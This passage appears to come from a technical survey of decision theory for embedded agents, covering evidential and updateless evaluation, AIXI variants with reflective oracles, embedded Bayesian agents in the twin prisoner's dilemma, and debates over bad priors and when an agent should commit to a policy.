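At the start, a policy-evidential agent rates taking only box B as best and is indifferent to whether it looks first. But once it has looked and seen the million, it would take both boxes, as evidential agents do in transparent Newcomb, because it now conditions on the contents of the box as well as on its future policy. Everitt and colleagues allow only policies that the agent would still choose at every later history, which excludes looking and then taking only box B (the first row). The agent therefore doesn't look, and takes one box.

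The action-evidential agent also avoids looking. The causal agent is indifferent to looking because it takes both boxes either way. The paper describes the winning behaviour as taking one box and being indifferent to looking. An updateless agent would do this, but none of the three agents does.

The causal agent will also pay to commit itself to taking one box. Suppose that, before the prediction is made, it can sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. It will pay $300,000 to sign, because this gives it $700,000 instead of the $501,000 it otherwise expects. The evidential agents refuse to sign because they expect to take one box without a contract.

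In the coin game, the agent can take $10 after tails, but after heads it gets $1,000 only if it would have refused the $10. The policy-evidential score favours taking, even before the toss. Suppose the hidden state makes the agent a refuser or a taker with equal probability, and the predictor knows which. Conditioning on a policy of refusing keeps every heads run but removes the half of the tails runs in which the agent takes, which raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. The agent makes no choice after heads, so conditioning doesn't make it more likely to be a refuser in those runs, and it still expects the $1,000 only half the time. Refusing therefore scores 2/3 × $500, or about $333. Taking scores the same amount plus 1/3 × $10, or about $337. Updateless evaluation gives $500 for refusing and $5 for taking.

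The shift in the probability of heads is strange, since the agent has no influence on the coin. Everitt and colleagues consider a similar worry, that an agent might plan improbable actions for rainy days to make rain look less likely. They answer that most such plans would fail their consistency requirement, because the agent would no longer want to carry them out once it rained.

### When AIXI predicts its own actions

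The universal distribution predicts any sequence by weighting the programs that could have printed it. An obvious way to give AIXI a model of itself is to have this distribution predict actions as well as percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* studies the resulting agent, joint AIXI. Joint AIXI conditions the distribution on the history and the next action to get a probability for the next percept, then plans as AIXI does. Conditioning on actions gives more weight to the programs that predicted them well, so joint AIXI is a kind of action-evidential agent.

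Joint AIXI can fail at a trivial task. Suppose each percept repeats the latest action. Ordinary AIXI learns this quickly, because its programs receive the actions as input and a very short program can copy them. In joint AIXI, a program has to print the actions as well, and AIXI's actions may not be computable. The paper proves that for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's distribution gives to the whole sequence of correct percepts falls to zero.

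If we rescale the distribution at every step so that its probabilities sum to one, it learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. So in the copying example, the missing probability went to the possibility that the sequence would stop, not to the wrong percept. The same kind of gap made planning once differ from replanning under Hutter's unrolled formula. Whether rescaling also works for environments that involve chance is an open problem.

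The theorem is also a worst-case result, because an adversary chooses the action sequence. Nobody has shown that joint AIXI would choose such a sequence. But there is no guarantee that it won't, since its own behaviour lies outside the class of hypotheses it considers. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) explains this by saying that "AIXI is too smart for AIXI to be able to understand it".

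### Reflective oracles

Adding the agent's policy to the class of hypotheses doesn't solve this. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain the difficulty with two agents that are uncertain about each other. If the second agent adds the first agent's policy to its class, its beliefs change, so its own best policy may change too. The new policy may then be missing from the first agent's class. Adding it may change the first agent's best policy, and so on. The agents need a class that already contains the best policies for agents that use that class.

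Reflective oracles provide one way for AIXI variants to model themselves. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the same oracle, such as whether a given program prints 1 with probability greater than 1/2.

The oracle avoids paradoxes of self-reference by answering at random when the true probability is exactly at the threshold. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, which is exactly at the threshold, so both answers are permissible.

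In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist. They used one to define reflective AIXI, whose environments are programs with access to the oracle. This agent's best policy is also computable with the oracle, so its class of environments includes ones that contain other reflective AIXI agents. Leike and others later showed that an ordinary program can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely, though the program can't compute how close it has come. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* points out that the agent still has unlimited computing power.

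An environment with an oracle can simulate the agent exactly. But this doesn't make reflective AIXI updateless, because, like AIXI, it only compares the results of feeding different actions into the environment's program. In the coin game, it therefore takes the $10 after tails, as it would have planned to do beforehand.

### Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth combines a reflective oracle with joint prediction of actions and percepts. The resulting agent, self-reflective AIXI, plans only one step ahead. At each history it picks the action with the highest expected total future reward, but it predicts its later actions instead of choosing them.

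Wyeth's reason is that an agent may not control everything it will do. For example, a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site might enter rooms where radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms because each time it would plan to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there.

The drawback appears in an example called *sink or swim*. An agent that swims very well is on an island and wants to reach another one. After jumping into the water, it could swim across or choose to sink. The best plan is to jump and then swim. But an agent that isn't sure it would choose to swim may never jump, and so never find out. If staying is worth 0, arriving is worth 10 and drowning is worth −100, it jumps only if it thinks the probability that it would swim is above 100/110, or about 91%.

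This example has no predictor, and its environment is action-only. An updateless agent would choose "jump, then swim", and AIXI would choose the same policy by working out its second action before its first. The one-step planner can miss that policy because it replaces the inner maximum in AIXI's formula with a prediction about itself.

Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust removes the problem. The claimed theorem is that, in a deterministic environment, an agent's policy is nearly optimal if the agent gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to the hypothesis that it is following its own policy in that environment, and δ is small enough. The theorem is now marked as broken in a note on the post. The proof relied on the agent valuing actions outside its policy accurately, but the agent can underestimate them. Wyeth thinks a different kind of oracle might allow a repair, but doubts that the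 theorem is true as stated.

*Sink or swim* seems to provide a counterexample. Suppose the agent's policy is to stay on the island, and it is 99% sure that it follows this policy in the true environment. When it considers jumping, it conditions on an action that it never takes under this policy, which rules out the hypothesis it was 99% sure of. Its expectations about jumping then come entirely from the hypotheses that shared the other 1%. If it sinks under those hypotheses, it stays, just as it predicted. High confidence in its own policy doesn't help the agent evaluate actions that the policy excludes.

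### Beliefs about universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues, a group mostly at Google that includes Hutter, published a fuller theory in November 2025. Their embedded Bayesian agents hold beliefs about universes. A universe, λ, gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so each one describes the agent and its environment together. After taking action a at history h, the agent updates its weights:

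w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here ρ is the weighted average of all the universes. The agent then updates on the percept in the usual way. Both steps matter, because an agent that considers universes where others think as it does will learn about them from its own choices.

The main illustration is the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, in which an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives 1 more than cooperating whatever the copy does, so an agent that treats the copy's action as fixed defects.

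An embedded agent can cooperate without being certain that it faces a copy. Suppose it gives weight 0.8 to universes where the other player acts as it does, and 0.2 to universes where the other player is unrelated and cooperates half the time. Suppose also that its own two actions are equally likely in both kinds of universe. If it cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.9, and its expected payoff is 1.8. If it defects, the other player cooperates with probability 0.1, and its expected payoff is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. With these payoffs, it cooperates whenever the weight on universes with a copy is above one half.

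Meulemans and colleagues argue that such beliefs follow from Occam's razor. A universe with two copies of the same agent can be described with one program and an instruction to run it twice. This is simpler than describing two unrelated agents, which takes two programs, so the universal prior gives the universe with copies more weight. They prove that under this prior an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other. If the agent's initial beliefs treated its policy and environment as independent, it would behave exactly like an ordinary Bayes-optimal agent.

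The agent is action-evidential because its policy must maximise expected reward at every history, using ρ's probability for the next percept given that history and the next action. The paper sets aside the policy-evidential version, partly because it is hard to formalise in this setting. It also notes that an ordinary agent could behave the same way if it were certain of a single environment with those percept probabilities. That environment is action-only, so planning once and replanning give the same policy in it, even though the agent models itself.

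In the coin game, suppose the predictor is perfect and a fraction p of the weight is on universes where the agent refuses the $10. Before the toss, the agent expects 500p from heads whatever it plans to do after tails, because it makes no choice after heads from which it could learn which kind of universe it is in. Refusing is worth 500p, and taking is worth 500p + 5. After tails, the agent would learn by refusing that it lives in a universe where heads would have paid $1,000, but the coin has already landed tails, so that payment is no longer available. The agent therefore takes the $10 under both evaluations.

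An action can be evidence only about percepts that come after it. The twin's choice affects the agent's reward after the agent has acted, so their similarity supports cooperation. In the coin game, the relevant payment is on another branch, so the agent's action is not evidence about it. But if a second toss will follow and the agent thinks it behaves the same way each time, paying now is evidence that heads will pay next time. That is worth 0.5 × $1,000 = $500, far more than the $10.

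Meulemans and colleagues also prove that when such agents play each other repeatedly, each agent's predictions converge to the truth along the history it experiences, provided its initial beliefs give some weight to the universe it is really in. The agents then approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each one's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with the others'. To satisfy the condition on initial beliefs, Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles or their own new construction, the reflective universal inductor.

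The convergence result makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because it covers only predictions about actions the agents actually take. Twins that always defect could each keep believing that the other would defect even if they themselves cooperated. Neither would ever see evidence against this belief, and defecting would be a best response to it. They would need further conditions to reach an equilibrium in which their beliefs about similarity are correct.

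### Choosing a program once

In the more radical model of *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), the environment computes the agent and can modify it. At every step the environment may produce a new program for the agent, so no boundary separates actions from percepts.

Write p₁ for the program that someone installs at the start, and p₂, p₃ and so on for the programs that the environment produces later. The value of a sequence of programs is

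V(p₁…pₜ) = Σ ρ(pₜ₊₁ | p₁…pₜ) · [γₜ₊₁ · u(p₁…pₜ₊₁) + V(p₁…pₜ₊₁)]

The sum runs over the possible next programs, ρ gives their probabilities, u is a utility function and γ is a discount weight. The optimal agent is the p₁ with the highest value. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the length of p₁ must be limited, because otherwise the best initial program might be infinitely long.

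AIXI's formula has a maximum for every cycle, but this one has a single maximum, over p₁. A designer who used it would be applying updateless evaluation, with ρ as the prior. In the coin game, a predictor that reads the installed program is part of the environment, and ρ can describe how it responds to different programs. The designer would calculate a score of 500 for a program that refuses and 5 for one that takes, and install the first. That program need not evaluate anything itself, because a single instruction to refuse after tails would earn as much as an elaborate planner that reached the same decision.

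The formula doesn't specify where the designer's probabilities come from. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", their symbol for the universe we live in. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* acknowledges that their model seems to capture every problem of embedded agents, but expresses doubt that a framework with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

The installed program also runs into difficulties if it has to reason about its own successors. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced work by Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents in this framework that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In the logical model they studied, one naive way of doing this leads to incorrect reasoning that lets an agent put off an important task forever.

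## If the two evaluations differ, from which beliefs should the policy be chosen?

In an action-only environment, both evaluations start from the same prior, and evidence corrects them equally. Suppose an agent begins with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. Ten observations that are each twice as likely under the true hypothesis shift those odds by a factor of 1,024, to about even. An updateless agent never lowers any world's original weight, but in these environments that doesn't change which option is best.

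If there are predictors, what an agent does in the actual world can affect a reward in a world that its observations have ruled out. An updateless agent still weights that reward by the ruled-out world's prior probability, so a mistake in the prior can affect its choices forever, no matter how much it observes.

### How a bad prior can trap AIXI

Even without predictors, an agent can correct its prior only with evidence it collects. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that some universal priors can keep AIXI following a poor policy forever.

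Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is its average future reward, weighted by the discount. For any computable policy π, however foolish, Leike and Hutter construct a prior that includes a "hell" environment. Hell behaves exactly like an ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from π. The prior gives hell a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is small.

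If ε is 0.1, hell starts out ten times as likely as the ordinary mixture. Both make the same predictions as long as the agent follows π, so the ratio stays at ten to one. Departing from π is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if it would earn the maximum reward under the ordinary mixture. AIXI therefore follows π as long as π is worth more than 0.1. For an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy has some universal prior under which AIXI would follow it.

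Leike and Hutter also construct a prior that makes AIXI indifferent between all policies for a lifetime of m cycles. In the programming language behind this prior, every program begins with m bits that scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all possible scrambles, no action is better than any other.

Updateless evaluation gives the same results here, since these environments are all action-only. But a single departure from π could free the agent from the hell prior, because any reward above 0 would show that it wasn't in hell, so Leike and Hutter mention extra exploration as a remedy. An updateless agent can't correct a bad prior about predictors this way.

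### Two predictors with opposite rules

In the original coin game, a perfect predictor pays $1,000 after heads only if the agent would refuse $10 after tails. Call it the refusal predictor, and give it prior probability p. With probability q, the agent instead faces a taking predictor, which runs the same game but pays the $1,000 only to agents that would have taken the $10. The agent can't tell which one it is playing. In any remaining worlds it gets the same offer after tails and nothing after heads. From the prior, the two policies are worth

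refuse: 0.5 × 1,000 × p = 500p

take: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1,000 × q = 5 + 500q

Refusing is better only if p exceeds q by more than 0.01. Seeing tails doesn't change the balance between p and q, because both predictors toss a fair coin. An updateless agent would keep the original weights in any case.

A preference for simple hypotheses need not settle the matter either. AIXI's own mixture contains no environment that responds to its policy, but an updateless agent could use the same kind of weights over programs that do. The programs for the two predictors differ in a single condition, and which one is shorter may depend on the programming language. If we ignore all other worlds, the scores are:

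| Program lengths | p | q | Refuse | Take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 250 | 255 |
| refusal predictor one bit shorter | 2/3 | 1/3 | 333 | 172 |
| taking predictor one bit shorter | 1/3 | 2/3 | 167 | 338 |

In an ordinary learning problem, one observation twice as likely under the longer program would cancel a one-bit difference in program length. Here that difference permanently decides the agent's behaviour.

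### When evidence still counts

Some predictors give an updateless agent a reason to use its evidence. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a game with a biased coin, whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent watches some practice tosses before the real one. If the agent loses the real toss, the predictor asks it for $10. If the agent wins, the predictor may pay it $100, depending on whether the agent would have handed over the $10 after losing.

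Suppose the predictor asks what the agent would have done after seeing the same practice tosses. Paying is the better policy only if the agent's estimated chance of losing the toss is below 10/11. After ten practice tosses that all land on the losing side, the estimate is 11/12, so an updateless agent refuses, just as if it had updated on them.

Alternatively, the predictor may average over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, and pay $100 with the overall probability that the agent would hand over the $10. The coin is fair on average, so raising that probability gains an expected 0.5 × $100 = $50 per unit of probability and costs at most $10 per unit. The agent should then pay regardless of which tosses it has seen. Demski and colleagues conclude that an updateless agent should take account of evidence exactly when the predictor's reasoning does.

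The same distinction matters for the opposite predictors. Suppose the agent learns, before the toss, that it is playing the refusal predictor. If each predictor cares only about what the agent would do in that predictor's own game, the agent can refuse in one game and take in the other. But suppose the taking predictor makes no offer of its own, and after heads pays agents that would take the *refusal* predictor's $10. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.6, the answer then depends on how much the agent has learned when it chooses its policy:

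| Beliefs used to score the policy | Refuse | Take |
|---|---|---|
| original prior | 200 | 302 |
| after learning which predictor it is, before the toss | 500 | 5 |
| after seeing tails | 0 | 10 |

The best choice changes twice as the agent updates on more of what it knows. If it uses its original prior, it takes the money because of a predictor it knows is absent. If it updates on the predictor's identity but not on the coin, it refuses. If it updates on everything, it takes the money because it has seen tails.

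Abram Demski gives a more fanciful example in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. An agent's prior gives a 50% chance each to Earth and to Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. On Earth, the agent faces Nesov's version of the coin game, in which a policy of paying $100 on tails is worth $4,950. If the lizards' reward is worth more than that, an updateless agent on Earth refuses to pay, although it can see that there are no lizards. Demski worries that because agents need broad priors to learn, their priors will include many worlds like Lizard World.

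### The argument for committing early

Before the coin game, an updating agent would pay to bind itself to the policy it then considers best. If it can rewrite its own code, it can do this for free by turning itself into an agent that carries out that policy. Supporters of updateless choice conclude that designers might as well build an updateless agent from the start, since an updating agent would stop updating as soon as it could.

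An agent built that way would also have no reason to change back. Demski and colleagues prove this for the version of updateless decision theory that chooses whole policies, assuming the world is "fair", meaning that rewards depend on what an agent does and not on how its code produces the behaviour. For every policy that includes rewriting itself, another produces the same outward behaviour without changing the code, and in a fair world both get the same score. The agent has already compared all policies, so it can't gain anything by rewriting itself.

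They find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. For Dai's first version, which chooses one response at a time, they need further assumptions, including that its separate choices don't interfere with each other.

The theorem measures gains by the agent's own prior. Two agents that give the taking predictor probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are equally content to stay as they are, so stability is not evidence that a prior is good. When an imaginary critic in Demski's post insists that an updateless agent departs from the best play on a branch only when it has a good reason, Demski answers that "'Prior reason' is not the same as 'good reason'."

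### Wyeth's objection

Wyeth objects to designers building an agent that is updateless from a state of ignorance, because the designers already know a great deal about their own world. An agent that chooses its policy from a much broader prior gives up rewards in that world to gain them in others, which Wyeth compares to a tax.

In the game where the taking predictor is absent, designers who know that only the refusal predictor exists value refusing at 500 and taking at 5. An agent that follows its original prior takes the money. By the designers' beliefs, this loses them 495 per game in exchange for a gain in a world they know isn't theirs.

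More learning wouldn't fix this, because an updateless agent's original prior keeps its influence, whereas ordinary Bayesian agents with different reasonable priors tend to agree as they gather evidence. Wyeth therefore considers a powerful updateless agent a failure of alignment, unless its prior is close to its designers' beliefs. Wyeth also doubts that such agents would often become powerful, since they would compete with agents that devote no resources to other worlds.

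Wyeth recommends that an agent keep updating at least until it knows as much as its designers. If the designers know which predictor they face but not how the coin will land, choosing the policy from their beliefs gives the middle row of the table, where the agent refuses and expects 500. For people who want to become updateless, Wyeth recommends committing from reasonably recent beliefs, perhaps everything they know at that moment.

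An updating agent that was free to rewrite itself might commit to a policy too soon, right after its creation, when it knew almost nothing. Wyeth suggests denying it that ability until it has matured. Alternatively, designers could give it a prior that makes early changes look dangerous, or build it to trust only them to change its code.

Such an agent would do badly against any predictors it met before it was allowed to commit. Wyeth thinks this hardly matters because real life contains almost no problems of this kind. This argument is more convincing for people than for software, since a rival might be able to read or run an agent's code.

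### Replies to Wyeth

The tax disappears if designers give the agent exactly their own prior, as Demski's imaginary critic proposes, because the agent would then make only the trades they would make. Demski answers that nobody knows how to write down the human prior, so a machine would have to learn it. Suppose the machine narrowed the possibilities to two priors, and a policy based on an even mixture of them would be catastrophic judged by the correct one. The critic agrees that the machine should then update on which prior is correct. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they ought to use. The proposed theory is "open-minded" because an agent following it revises its prior as it learns more about which prior is right.

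Another reply is that the other worlds may be real. A commenter argued that a collection of all mathematically possible universes could be simpler to describe than any one universe in it, so an agent shouldn't dismiss the possibility that they all exist. Wyeth answered that specifying which of those universes is ours takes extra information, which roughly cancels the saving. Even if the other worlds exist, the payments make sense only for someone who cares what happens there, and Wyeth says we care only about this one.

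### How much should an agent learn first?

Wyeth's proposal leaves open how recent the beliefs should be. Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that no general rule can determine this. Any piece of information may help an agent choose better, but acting on it may also break a bargain with the versions of itself that would have learned something else.

An agent can't avoid choosing between its prior and its updated beliefs by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, it has already updated. Otherwise, it has made the decision from its prior, with all the prior's mistakes.

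Soto's main example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver gets 10 for going straight while the other swerves, 0 for swerving while the other goes straight, 5 if both swerve and -100 if they crash. If a driver waits to see what the other does and swerves when necessary, the other can exploit this by committing to go straight. So a driver has an advantage if they commit first, before thinking about the other driver at all.

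Now suppose both drivers start out 97% sure that the other will swerve. For each, the expected value of going straight is 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7, and that of swerving is 0.97 × 5 = 4.85. Both therefore commit to going straight, and they crash. Each did what was best by its prior, but a little more thought about the other driver might have prevented the crash.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early developer of related decision theories, replied that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepts this but says that the earlier self must still decide which later actions may depend on which information, and agents with different priors will decide differently. Soto sees no convincing reason to expect even very intelligent agents to have priors that let them coordinate.

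A commenter on Soto's post proposed a simpler rule, that agents should update on calculations but not on observations. A predictor could use the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, asking for money if the digit is odd and rewarding a policy of paying if the digit is even. An agent following this rule would refuse to pay once it had worked out that the digit was odd. The commenter was willing to lose such games to avoid policies based on bad mathematics. Soto doubts that the line between calculation and observation is sharp, and warns that other agents might still seek an advantage by committing before they calculate.

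Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes choosing a policy from early beliefs, though not the earliest, and letting the policy specify how to use later ones. The agent's beliefs come from a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. An agent with time for n stages of computation might choose its policy after log n of them, or about 20 stages out of a million with a base-2 logarithm. An agent that chooses earlier handles more predictors correctly but relies on cruder beliefs, and Demski offers no principled way to set the delay.

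Under a later proposal, which Demski calls Eventual Learning, the agent chooses its policy from beliefs that may lag far behind the present but eventually include each observation. Demski imagines a predictor that returns every week, always citing the same coin toss, and asks for another $100. Had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid. An updateless agent pays forever, but an agent that satisfies Eventual Learning pays for a while and stops once its beliefs include the toss. If the predictor tossed a new coin every week, this agent could keep paying, because its beliefs would never include the latest toss. Demski uses the condition to show how updateless choice conflicts with learning, and doesn't claim that rationality requires it.

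Demski also sketches an approach that treats the choice of policy as a bargain between the two possible results of the toss. Suppose the agent has $500, the predictor will ask for $100 five times, and a fair bargain maximises the product of the agent's final wealth in the two cases. Agreeing twice gives $20,500 × $300, or 6.15 million, which is slightly more than the 6.1 million from agreeing three times. Agreeing every time gives zero. Bargaining would limit how much the agent sacrifices for a world that isn't actual, but Demski calls the idea hand-wavy and leaves the details open.

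In comments on the 2017 post, Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use one stage of its beliefs to decide how to use the next. Soto replied that extra stages only move the problem to the earliest stage, which still has to choose using poor beliefs. Demski would rather follow human intuitions about which facts an agent should set aside. An agent that updates too little might hand control to beings we don't believe exist, and one that updates too much might miss valuable cooperation. Soto agrees that studying people's actual priors is more promising than looking for a theorem that covers every prior.
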